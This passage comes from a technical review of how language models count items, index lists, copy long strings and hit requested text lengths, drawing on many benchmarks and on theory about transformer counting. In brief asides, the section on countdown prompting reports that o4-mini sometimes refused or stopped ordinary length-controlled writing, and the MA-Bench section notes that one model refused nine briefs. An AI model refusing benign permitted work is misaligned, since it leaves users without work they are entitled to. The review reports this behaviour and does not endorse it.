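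Finding the entries may be hard partly because a count requires a model to check everything. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, had models search word lists of about 128,000 tokens for a run of consecutive words that met certain conditions. Each list contained exactly one such run, so the right answer was the same whether the researchers asked for any matching run or all of them. Most models were much less accurate when asked for all, though Claude Opus 4.6 improved. The task involves no counting, but a model that stops looking too early will also undercount.

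### The newest scores

Results for more recent models come from smaller samples. Sandlund used Oolong's synthetic method to generate 30 new questions for each length and gave GPT-5.4 the full document. GPT-5.4 scored 0.72 at 10,000 tokens, 0.60 at 40,000 and 0.48 at 320,000, while random guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.23. The overall decline is clear, but with so few questions, differences of several points between neighbouring lengths could easily be due to chance.

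*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 synthetic Oolong questions with inputs of 128,000 tokens when it read the text directly, and 86% with software that let it run programs on the text. The direct-reading score is close to Gemini 3 Pro's 62.4 at the same length, and the margin of error for 50 questions is about 13 points, so these figures don't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Gemini 3 Pro at the task.

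GPT-5.6 Sol could count only 94 identical letters when Dai and Fan tested it without written reasoning. Its 64% score on Oolong does not contradict that result, because it had written reasoning on Oolong and many of the questions do not need an exact count. Oolong therefore measures whether a model can draw roughly correct conclusions from many records, not the share of its totals that are exact.

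### Dice rolls in a conversation

Events in a conversation have no clear markers of where they begin and end, unlike the texts in the synthetic inputs. For the real part of Oolong, Bertsch and colleagues used transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Episodes last four to five hours, and their transcripts average about 55,000 tokens. Fans have recorded the show's dice rolls and spells by hand, and the researchers used these records as the answer key. They asked, for example, how many rolls an episode contains, how many spells a certain character cast, or which three spells came first.

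Counting rolls requires following the conversation. In one passage, seven players roll for their place in the turn order while the game master calls out ranges of numbers. One player announces 21 and then corrects it to 22, which is still one roll. In another passage, a player misunderstands a rule, and the group agrees to undo the roll and repeat it. The two throws count as one roll. A program that searched for numbers, or for the word "roll", would therefore get the wrong total.

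Gemini 3 Pro had the best score for a single episode, 64.7. Missing knowledge of the game explains only a little of the shortfall, since supplying lists of spell levels and roll types improved GPT-5's score by 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.6. The models had not memorized the answers either. Without the transcript, the best run of any model got 6 out of 100 questions right.

At about 55,000 tokens, the models did roughly as well on these transcripts as on synthetic inputs of similar length. The transcripts contain fewer things to count, since most of what the players say has nothing to do with dice or spells, while nearly every line of a synthetic input matters for the answer. But the events in the transcripts are unmarked and harder to recognize, so the similar scores do not show that unmarked events are as easy to count as marked records.

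### Sentences and paragraphs

Direct tests of counting the sentences or paragraphs in a document are hard to find. Sandlund trained a small model partly on such questions, including how many sections have more sentences with a proper noun than without one. But the published results cover only RULER and Oolong, so they do not show how well the model answers these questions.

The nearest evidence suggests that a model is unlikely to give an exact count for a long document if it has to answer immediately. The highest counting capacity in Dai and Fan's catalogue is 627, which a report of 700 sentences would exceed. Sentences differ from one another, which helps a model keep its place, but the model also has to recognize where each one ends. In Oolong, models make many mistakes in finding and totalling the relevant entries even when the texts are clearly separated and the labels are correct.

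Paragraphs should be easier to count than sentences, because there are fewer of them and a line break usually marks where each one ends. Most models can count well over eight letters, so they should be able to count the paragraphs on a page that has eight. This is an inference from other tasks, though, and headings, lists and quotations can also make it unclear what counts as a paragraph.

Exact match may also be the wrong standard for counting sentences in long documents. *SpeedRead* compared two sentence splitters that differed by about 5%, which would be 35 sentences in a report of 700. To tell whether a model miscounted or just split the text differently, an examiner would have to mark the sentence boundaries first, much as Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct labels.

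## Can models find the nth item of a list or copy the list exactly?

A model that correctly counts the paragraphs on a page may still quote the wrong one when a user asks for the second to last. Someone who knows only that the list "fig, plum, fig, pear, lime, fig, plum" has seven items can't name the second to last. They also have to work out that it is item 7 − 2 + 1 = 6, and then find that item. Copying the list also requires keeping one's place, because the copier has to know which item comes next at every step and when to stop.

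### Four ways to point at an item

*The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways of identifying an item in a list. These examples use the list K, D, R, M, T. *L* is the list's length, *n* is the number in the question, and *r* is the position of any item named in the question.

| Direction | Question | Place | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from the start | Which item is third from the beginning? | n = 3 | R |
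| Backward from the end | Which item is second from the end? | L − n + 1 = 4 | M |
| Forward from an item | Which item is two places after D? | r + n = 4 | M |
| Backward from an item | Which item is one place before M? | r − n = 3 | R |

They also asked each question in reverse, giving an item and asking how far it was from the starting point. The lists had 5, 10 or 20 items, either letters or words. Every prompt began with three solved examples of the same kind of question, to show the expected format and whether the numbering started at 0 or 1. In the main tests, the models had to answer immediately.

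### The right total and the wrong item

As a control, Zhang and colleagues asked models how many items a list had. In Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, the 2-billion-parameter model gave the right total 78% of the time, the 4-billion model 96% and the 9-billion model 100%.

Qwen3.5-9B, the 9-billion-parameter version, could also find an item in a 20-item list 83.9% of the time when given its position from the start, but only 16.1% of the time when given its position from the end. The 2-billion version scored 22.9% from the start and 5.8% from the end, hardly better than the 5% expected from guessing. Wrong answers to the from-the-end questions were spread unevenly over the list. The 4-billion version kept returning items from the same few positions, whichever position it was asked for.

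Models also had trouble when they had to count from another item in the list. Qwen3.5-9B gave the correct distance between two items in a list of 20 15.2% of the time, although other model families did better. Larger Gemma and GPT models were almost perfect when counting from the start of a list but remained unreliable when counting from the end.

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call speculative. As a model reads a list, it may attach a running number to each item. The last item's number is then the total, and to find the fourth item, the model only has to search for the number 4. But the model can't number items by their distance from the end, because it processes each item before it has seen the rest of the list. To find the fourth item from the end, it has to subtract from the total and then search for the result, all in a single pass.

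Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made such errors on much shorter lists. When asked for the second-to-last of the letters X, V, Z, Y, with no solved examples, it gave the wrong letter 27% of the time. It was also wrong most of the time when asked for the second-to-last of two branches of Python code, one for the status code 200 and one for 404. The code test is weaker evidence than the letters because each branch takes up two lines, so Claude may have counted lines instead of branches, and because few people would call the first of two things "second to last".

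### Reasoning, training and Python lists

Written reasoning helped the larger models. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, the average accuracy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on lists of letters rose from 63% to 94%, and nearly all of the gain came from the backward questions. The 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 did no better or slightly worse. The token limit may have contributed, since 256 tokens are enough to number 20 letters once, but a model that first restates the question or checks its work could run out.

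Zhang and colleagues also trained models on about 70,000 practice questions about positions in lists, code and tables, most of which involved counting backward or relative to another item. Training with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, improved all four of the small models they compared. Updating every weight helped less consistently, but the comparison was uneven because those runs used only a fifth of the questions, while the LoRA runs went through the full set once at a learning rate five times as high.

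The training also helped the model with a new task, giving the value of a Python expression. Python numbers list items from 0 and uses negative numbers to count from the end. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 before and after LoRA training, with example values for the list xs = [2, 4, 1, 0, 3].

| Kind of index | Example | Value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
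| Forward | xs[1] | 4 | 93% | 99% |
| Backward | xs[-2] | 0 | 17% | 71% |
| Calculated | xs[2+2] | 3 | 22% | 68% |
| Chained with another operation | sorted(xs)[2] | 2 | 23% | 72% |
| Taken from the list itself | xs[xs[0]] | 1 | 6% | 44% |

The average rose from 32.2% to 70.8%. The larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved less, from 43.8% to 52.6%. The study describes 20 questions of each kind, which cannot produce a score of 17%, so these percentages must come from repeated runs or a larger sample. The gap between the first two rows matches the gap on plain lists, so the models probably did not merely misunderstand the phrase "from the end".

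### Miscounts on equally short lists

The near-perfect totals seem to contradict *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026), which found frequent miscounts on lists of 3 to 15 words. With common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Qwen 2.5 32B counted all 20 lists of ten words correctly but only one of the 20 lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12.

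However, the two studies have no model in common. Ait Hou and colleagues tested older open-weight models, such as Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They gave the models a single instruction with no solved examples, and their lists were words in brackets with only spaces between them.

The exact wording of the question probably matters little, since the errors persisted across three paraphrases. The spaces may matter more, because replacing commas with spaces lowered the counting capacity of all six open-weight models in Dai and Fan's tests.

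The solved examples could have let a model give the right count without counting. Zhang and colleagues drew the example lists independently of the test list, but they do not report whether the lists also differed in length. If all four lists in a prompt had 20 items, a model could repeat the number 20 from the examples.

Qwen3.5-9B probably didn't need that help. Its counting capacity was still 35 when Dai and Fan gave it no examples and switched off its written reasoning. That figure is for identical letters, but it makes correct totals plausible for lists of up to 20 items. The simplest explanation is that newer models count short lists better than older ones. Neither study shows whether Qwen3.5 would also miscount bracketed words.

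Even the older models could count these lists. When Ait Hou and colleagues had three of them write out the items before answering, accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 words rose to at least 97%. Linear probes could also usually recover the right count from inside a model that was answering wrongly.

### Copying long strings

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) found that five leading models often failed to reproduce a text exactly, even though copying requires neither arithmetic nor a numerical answer. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus.

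In one task, the models copied strings that were 128 to 4,095 symbols long and used only two different symbols. The researchers built some of these strings by repeatedly writing a string twice with a random symbol in between, so the result repeats itself at every scale. Starting from 0, for example, two rounds might give 010 and then 0100010. Other strings were about 95% *a* and the rest *b*.

In the second task, which was closer to ordinary work, the models received 200 to 500 simulated sensor readings, separated by commas, and had to rewrite them as a Python list. The readings repeated every 2 to 10 values, as measurements of a swinging pendulum might.

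All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, which counts a whole copy as wrong if one item is wrong. With a constant error rate of 0.1% per item, a model would copy 200 items perfectly 82% of the time and 500 items 61% of the time.

A separate test of repetition avoids this problem by keeping the length at 1,000 letters. Wen and colleagues repeated a random block of 4 to 10 letters, each an *a* or a *b*, to fill the string, then flipped each letter with a fixed probability. With blocks of four letters, flipping 2% of the letters leaves about 92% of the blocks intact, while flipping 25% leaves about 32%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied the string less accurately when more of the blocks were intact.

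A second group, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), found the same effect with different strings in *Copying Under Repetition*. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed when the string contained long runs of one letter, so length alone cannot explain the failures.

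### Matching the surroundings instead of the position

Wen and colleagues describe two ways to copy. A model can keep track of its position, so that after writing three items it looks up the fourth. Or it can search the original for the last few items it wrote and write whatever follows them. The second method works well in ordinary text, where a sequence of several words seldom occurs twice, but it fails when the text repeats itself.

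Suppose the original is

x y x y x z

and the copy so far is x y x. The next letter should be y. But the last two letters of the copy, y x, occur twice in the original, followed once by y and once by z. A model that matches two letters may therefore write z and skip part of the string. Later, when the copy has reached x y x y x, the same ambiguity can lead it to write another y where the z belongs, which makes the copy too long. Matching four letters would resolve the second case, because y x y x occurs only once in the original. It would not help in the first, where the copy has only three letters and those three also occur twice. A string that repeats for hundreds of letters defeats any short match.

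Tracking position is hard for a transformer because the distance between an item and its copy changes with the length of the list. That distance is a little over 200 tokens for a list of 200 single-token items and a little over 500 for a list of 500. Common positional encodings make it easier to look back by a fixed distance, so the researchers propose 2D-RoPE, which numbers tokens by row and column instead.

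The researchers think that current models mix the two methods, and they looked for evidence inside a small transformer. They trained a two-layer model on strings of up to 100 digits and examined a string it had copied wrongly. Its last layer attended to the correct digits but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. This supports the explanation for the small model. The study did not examine attention in GPT-5.5 and the other models, so the only evidence for them is that their errors follow the expected pattern.

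A model can also fail the repetition test without losing its place. When almost every block is intact, a model that continues the pattern will miss the rare flipped letter. Exact match does not distinguish this error from losing track of position, and in both cases the model has followed the local pattern instead of reading the letter at the right position.

When a model copies a string of identical letters, the only difficulty is knowing when to stop. Every match gives the right next letter, and the last few letters look the same whether the copy has 50 letters or 300. When Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 to copy 300 *b*'s, one reply contained 79,984 characters. The output limit was 20,000 tokens, and tokenizers often combine four *b*'s into one token, so the reply probably ended only because it reached the limit. On other strings of 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 stopped early or returned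 nothing. It gave 112 empty replies to the 500 strings with long runs and none to the 250 random strings.

### Copying into a tool call

Agents often have to copy data to pass it to another program. Dai and Fan tested this with the rows of letters from their counting experiments. They gave two models a tool that records a sequence and told them to call it with an exact copy of the row. They compared the number of items in the copy with the number in the prompt.

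The study identifies the two models only by their counting capacities, which match those of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Model | Counting capacity | Longest reliable copy | Errors beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 420 | 50 to 200 items too few |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 448 | up to 475 items too many |

When copying the row, Gemini left out blocks containing a round number of items. This resembles its counting errors, which were often exactly 100 too low. Claude instead repeated parts of the row.

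Claude could reproduce a row five times as long as the longest it could reliably count. The copy only has to end where the original does, so the model doesn't need the number 448. Dai and Fan attribute the longer range to the model's ability to refer back to the original at every step of copying. In a row of identical letters, though, the model can tell which letter it has reached only by position. Their test doesn't separate errors in reading the row from errors in keeping its place or deciding when to stop.

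The boundaries of 420 and 448 apply to identical items, so a model might still copy a list of 500 different names correctly. Copying errors are a more realistic risk with the sensor readings in Wen and colleagues' test, and with logs and spreadsheet columns that repeat the same few values. If a model retypes such data for a counting program and drops 100 entries, even a correct program will return a total that is 100 too low. Dai and Fan point out that a tool can avoid this by accepting a reference to the stored data, so the model doesn't have to retype it.

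## Can models write a text of a requested length?

Claude Sonnet 5 could copy a row of 448 letters without needing a count, because the copy only had to end where the original did. When asked for a 250-word abstract, a model has no original to follow, so it has to track how many words it has written, estimate how many the remaining content needs, and end at the right length. If it reaches word 230 before starting the conclusion, only 20 words remain for it. A person would finish the draft, check the word count and cut or add, but a model writes one token at a time and can't delete any. Training can build a rough internal measure of length (at least one model tracks the width of the line it is writing), but the model still has to use that measure to adjust what it writes.

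Writing a requested number of sentences should be easier than writing a requested number of words. There are fewer sentences to count, and the last one can be as long as its content needs instead of having to use exactly the number of words left.

### LIFEBench

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 360 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The tasks were 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries of documents with 10,000 to 15,000 words. Each task was paired with every combination of ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192, and three kinds of limit (exactly, at most and at least), which makes 10,800 requests. Lengths were measured in words for English and characters for Chinese.

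The benchmark has two measures. The length deviation is the relative error:

d = (length written − length requested) / length requested

The length score converts this error into a number from 0 to 100. For exact requests it is

S = 100·e^(5d) if the text is too short
S = 100·e^(−2d) if the text is too long

A text that is 10% too long scores 82, and one that is 10% too short scores 61. The researchers penalize a text more for being too short because a reader can delete extra words. The table gives some of the models' average scores and the average size of their errors, ignoring direction.

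| Model | Error, exact requests | Score, exactly | Score, at most | Score, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 33% | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19% | 57.6 | 97.2 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

On exact requests, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. Scores for "at most" are much higher, partly because any short answer passes.

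Most models handled short requests reasonably well and long ones badly. Up to 128 words, o3-mini scored above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70. Between 256 and 2,048 words, o3-mini stayed above 70 but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 81 to 37. From 4,096 words on, no model consistently scored above 40. Nearly all the models did worse in Chinese, where they tended to write too much. Summaries were the lowest-scoring task for 19 of the 26 models. The long input seems to be part of the reason, since 21 models did worse at continuing a text when that text was longer.

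All of these models are old. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) ran the same tasks on newer ones, but with requested lengths of 32 to 1,024 tokens instead of lengths in words. The average error on exact requests was 66% for Claude Opus 4.6, 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 135% for GPT-5.4. These models scored 98.9 or higher on "at least" requests but 51.5 to 70.7 on "at most" requests, so they mostly wrote too much. These results don't show that newer models are worse at controlling length, because people rarely ask for a number of tokens and token boundaries aren't visible to a model.

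### The same error on a short and a long text

Suppose a model writes 105 words for a 100-word abstract and 4,200 words for a 4,000-word report. Both texts are 5% too long, and LIFEBench gives both a score of 90. Both fail if the length must match exactly, and both pass if an error of 5% is allowed. If an error of 10 words is allowed instead, the abstract passes but the report fails because it is 200 words too long.

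The choice of standard matters even more over many texts. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve around the requested length, with a standard deviation of 5%. These are the shares of texts that would pass:

| Standard | 100-word abstract | 4,000-word report |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 8% | 0.2% |
| Within 10 words | 96% | 4% |
| Within 5% | 73% | 68% |
| No longer than requested | 54% | 50% |

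Exact match makes the model look 40 times worse at reports, although its relative error is the same. The last row matters for submission forms with a strict limit, because a model asked for exactly that many words will exceed the limit about half the time. Asking for fewer words is safer.

### Missing by a word or two

Current models often miss even very short length targets, but usually not by much. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off and 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average error across eleven models was 0.7 words. When the researchers accepted any length from 8 to 12 words, Sonnet succeeded every time.

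Some of these misses happen because the natural answer to a question differs in length from the one requested. GPT-4o mini was told to avoid any number of words other than five, but it answered "The capital of France is Paris", which has six.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three small open-weight models to write summaries with a set number of sentences, from 5 to 30 (*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*). Qwen3-8B wrote the requested number 36% of the time and was off by 3.8 sentences on average. Llama 3.1 8B did so 47% of the time, with an average error of 2.9 sentences. These errors are large for such short summaries, though larger models may do better.

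Tests of paragraph counts are often looser. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that sets a range, such as two to three paragraphs, and counts paragraphs by splitting the text at line breaks. A heading on its own line therefore counts as a paragraph, so a model can fail even when it writes the right number of paragraphs.

### Stopping far short

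Models make a different kind of error in long stories. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) had five models write stories for 10,272 prompts, each of which specified an approximate word count. The average requested length was 6,242 words, and half of the requests were for between 3,000 and 7,000.

| Model | Average length in words | Average error | Within 10% of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
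| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,817 | 16.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6,651 | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3,274 | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,155 | 36.9% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,946 | 39.9% | 12.8% |

Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek wrote about half the requested length. GPT-5.4's average was close to the requested length only because stories that were too long offset others that were too short. Fewer than one in ten of its stories came within 10% of the requested length.

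Output limits can't explain why the stories were too short. The limit was 65,536 tokens for Gemini and 128,000 for the others, and a 3,000-word story needs only a few thousand tokens.

### Refusals and cut-off texts

Sometimes a model doesn't attempt the full text. In LIFEBench, some replies broke off early or stated that the model could not write that much. These replies were much more common when the requested length was above 4,096 words, and at 8,192 words they made up over 10% of replies on average.

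Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also asked 26 models for at least 32,768 words, or fewer where a model's output limit was lower. Only seven reached the requested length, even in the longest tenth of their outputs. The provider's output limit prevented Gemini 2.0 Flash and some Qwen models from reaching it, but the other models that fell short stopped well before their limits.

A text can also lose its ending because the model wrote too much. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, had models write briefs under a length cap and truncated those that were too long. With reasoning effort set to medium, it truncated all 30 briefs by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27 of 30 by Claude Opus 5, but none of the 50 by GPT-6 Astra. Astra's briefs averaged 7,084 words without the cap. With it, they averaged 2,333 words and ranged from 2,146 to 2,504. At least one recent model can therefore reliably stay under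 a limit in texts of more than 2,000 words. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to write nine of its 50 briefs, possibly because of their subject rather than the length limit.

### Methods and the errors they leave

The simplest remedy is to make the model count in the text itself. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) had models write a countdown with one number before each word, as in "5 Figs 4 ripen 3 in 2 late 1 summer 0". A program then removed the numbers. For texts of 1 to 1,000 words on any subject, the countdown reduced GPT-4.1's average error from 24% to 0.02% and raised the share of texts with exactly the requested length from 1.9% to 94.2%. On LIFEBench's requests for an exact length, which go up to 8,192 words, it reduced the error from 22% to 6%, and 39% of the texts had the exact length.

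However, the countdown can make the writing worse. On a set of ordinary chat questions, it raised GPT-4.1's exact matches from 9.7% to 74.9% but lowered an AI judge's quality score from 4.8 to 4.1. Writing a free draft first, then revising it with the countdown, raised the quality score to 5.3 and still gave 66.9% exact matches. The countdown also made o4-mini less accurate, raising its average error on the texts of up to 1,000 words from 4% to 48%. The model sometimes refused or stopped after a few numbers, possibly because the countdown resembled a request to reveal its hidden reasoning.

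A program can keep the count instead. Xiao and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence, inserted the length so far and let it continue. For summaries of 100 to 400 words, this cut Qwen3-8B's average error from 61 words to 21. For summaries of 5 to 30 sentences, the error fell from 3.8 sentences to 0.6, and 79% had exactly the requested number of sentences.

Other methods check the length after the model has finished a draft. Either the model writes several drafts and a program picks the one closest to the requested length, or the model revises one draft after a program reports how far off it is. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared these methods on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, requesting exact lengths from 32 to 1,024 tokens. They included their own method, in which a second model predicts how much text would follow each possible next token and picks the token that best fits the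 remaining length.

| Method | Passes | Average error left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 71% |
| Written countdown | 1 | 141% |
| Second model guides each token | 1 | 44% |
| Best of eight drafts | 8 | 29% |
| Running count from a program | 8 | 16% |
| Revision after a program has counted | 8 | 14% |
| Revision with guided tokens | 8 | 6% |

The first revision reduces the error the most. Two passes bring it down to 20%, and going from four to eight passes only lowers it from 15% to 14%. The countdown probably does so badly here because it counts tokens, which the model can't reliably pair with numbers.

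A writer can also set a word budget for each section. Zhang, Yang and colleagues mention a prompt called Plan-and-Write that combines a plan with word counting, but they don't report its error. Suppose a 4,000-word report has eight sections of 500 words, and the error in each section has a standard deviation of 10%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the whole report is 10%/√8, or about 3.5%. But if every section runs 10% over, so does the report. Section budgets therefore help with random errors but not with consistent overruns, unless a program counts the words in each section and the writer adjusts later sections to compensate.

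Training can also reduce length errors. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward was 1 minus the relative error in length, with a minimum of 0. They also trained the models to count the words in their own texts. On LIFEBench requests of up to 4,000 words, Qwen2.5-7B's error fell from 31% to 17% with the length reward alone and to 11% when counting training was added. For Llama 3.1 8B, the combined training reduced the error from 41% to 13%, but accuracy on a school mathematics test also fell, from 82% to 75%. Training on example texts of the right length, without a reward, increased the errors of all four models in the study.

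### Weak counting and other causes

Giving a model a running count from a program is the most direct test of whether models miss the target length because they lose count. The count cut Qwen3-8B's error by about two-thirds, to 21 words, so losing count probably caused much of the error that disappeared. The remaining 21 words need another explanation, such as misjudging how much space the content will take. But inserting the count after every sentence also works as a reminder of the limit. Xiao and colleagues did not test the reminder without the count, so the reminder may account for part of the improvement. The benefit was less clear for the smaller Qwen3-4B. When the requested length was in tokens, the running count raised the share of its summaries within 10 tokens of the target from 12% to 21%, but its average error rose slightly, from 58 tokens to 61.

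Models are also bad at estimating the length of their own texts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had models state their word count at the end of a text. Models tended to report too few words when they had exceeded a short target, and too many when they had fallen short of a long one. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its text had a different length.

Better counting may not be enough, though. Zhang, Du and colleagues trained models only to count their own words, and the models' scores for following length requests barely changed. When reinforcement learning on length followed this training, scores were about 4 points higher on average than with reinforcement learning alone. A model may need to learn separately how to use a count while writing.

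The wording of a request also affects how often a model meets the requested length. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote exactly the requested number of words 81% of the time when Zhan and colleagues used the prompt "Answer using exactly N words", but only 36% of the time with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". A low score on length can therefore reflect how a model responds to an instruction as well as how well it counts.

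A habit from training is the most plausible cause of the very short stories. A model that merely lost count should write too much about as often as too little, but Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek averaged around 3,000 words when the average request was twice that. Training on long texts can change such habits. LongWriter, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for long writing, scored 22 points higher than the original on LIFEBench's requests for 8,192 words. But its average error over all lengths was 102%, compared with 70% for the original, which suggests that it had learned to write longer texts but not to control their length.

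## What can a transformer count in principle?

Miscounts could come from the transformer's design or from the weights it learns in training. Theorists study the design by choosing weights by hand to show that a network can do a task, or by proving that no choice of weights would work. Their results suggest that transformers may be able to count better than their error rates imply, and several of the proven limits depend on assumptions that large models don't meet.

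### From a proportion back to a number

Attention averages, so its output reflects proportions rather than totals. If the last token attends equally to every item in the list "fig, plum, fig, pear, lime, fig, plum", the figs get 3/7 of the weight. They would also get 3/7 in a list twice as long with the same mix. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) proves that a transformer cannot tell the string "10" from "1100" if it has no positional encoding and every token can draw on all the others. The proof does not apply to language models, because their tokens cannot draw on later ones and nearly all these models have some positional signal.

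A transformer can recover a count by using a marker, a token that occurs exactly once. If the last token attends equally to N tokens, the marker gets a weight of 1/N, from which the network can work out N. But the weights for consecutive values of N get closer together as N grows. 1/10 and 1/11 differ by about 0.009, while 1/300 and 1/301 differ by only about 0.00001.

Rounding can erase such small differences. Many models compute in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 1/256 and 1/128, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/32,768 apart. The gap between 1/N and 1/(N + 1) is 1/(N(N + 1)), which first falls below that spacing at N = 181. From there a tie is possible, but the first one comes at N = 190:

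1/190 = 172.46/32,768
1/191 = 171.56/32,768

In the 16-bit format bfloat16, 1/190 and 1/191 both round to 172/32,768, so a network that represents a text's length n as 1/n could not tell 190 tokens from 191. Between 257 and 512 tokens, 256 different lengths have to share 128 values. In a 32-bit format, two lengths can share a value only from about 12 million tokens.

This is a toy case because it stores the whole count in one number. A model has thousands of coordinates per token and can spread a count over many of them, much as people write 190 with three digits. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) do this with positions, writing each in binary with one coordinate per digit. Rounding to bf16 is then harmless up to about 10³⁸ tokens, provided the network's width and depth grow with the logarithm of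 the length. An earlier design, which stored each position in a short vector of fractions, already fails to distinguish position 7 from position 6 in bf16.

Real models also count past the toy limit, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with its capacity of 618.

### Building a counter by hand

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024, since revised) describes two ways to set the weights of a one-layer transformer so that it gives a target count. The paper relates the difficulty of counting to the number of coordinates *d* in each token's vector, the vocabulary size *m* and the text length *n*.

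The first construction is a histogram, in which every token in the vocabulary has its own coordinate. Averaging the token vectors in the fruit list gives 3/7 in the fig coordinate, 2/7 in the plum coordinate and 1/7 each for pear and lime. Multiplying by the list's length, which the network has to get from a positional signal, turns these into 3, 2, 1 and 1. An MLP then reads off the coordinate for the fruit in question.

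This is exact only if the number of coordinates, *d*, is at least the vocabulary size, *m*. With fewer coordinates, some token vectors overlap. If the vectors for "fig" and "plum" overlap by 0.1, every ten plums raise the count of figs by one. Yehudai and colleagues prove that once the vocabulary is at least twice the number of coordinates, some texts cause an error on the order of √n.

Large models have more tokens in their vocabularies (typically 50,000 to 200,000) than coordinates in their vectors (12,288 in GPT-3, for example). But random vectors with 12,288 coordinates typically overlap by only about 0.009, so 100 occurrences of "plum" would shift the count of "fig" by about one. That is enough to make an exact count wrong, but much too little to explain answers that are off by hundreds.

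The second construction, CountAttend, works like the marker. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so if "fig" occurs three times, each fig gets a weight of about 1/3. The last fig also carries a tag that the others lack. Attention scales this tag by about 1/3, and an MLP converts 1/3 into 3. CountAttend needs far fewer coordinates than the histogram, on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

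The conversion is the step that needs a wide MLP. An MLP with one hidden layer builds a curve out of straight pieces, and here the curve has to follow 1/x closely enough for every count to round correctly. Yehudai and colleagues use four neurons for each possible count, so the MLP's width grows in proportion to *n*. They also argue that the width of such an MLP must grow at least this fast, because the curve has to bend at least once in every stretch of three counts.

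That argument fails for large counts. A straight line through the points for 97 and 100 misses the points for 98 and 99 by only 0.02. Each straight piece can cover the counts from roughly one square number to the next (81 to 100, then 100 to 121) before the error reaches 0.5, so about √n pieces are enough for counts up to n, or around 100 pieces for counts up to 10,000.

A network of GPT-3's size has 49,152 neurons in each MLP block, enough for counts up to 12,288 even at four neurons per count. The steepness of the curve is a harder problem to avoid. Near 1/300, its slope is 90,000, so an error of 0.00001 in the attention output changes the answer by 0.9.

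A network with many layers can also combine neighbouring items in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 items. Brösamle and Eckstein use such a tree to track the state of a simple machine as it reads a text. The same tree could count items by adding the totals of two neighbouring blocks at each step, and GPT-3's 96 layers would be more than enough for this.

### The size of the weights

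In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) work out how large the weights must be when a single attention head does all the counting. Their network, which has no MLP, counts the spaces in a text and outputs a rounded weighted sum of the final vector's coordinates.

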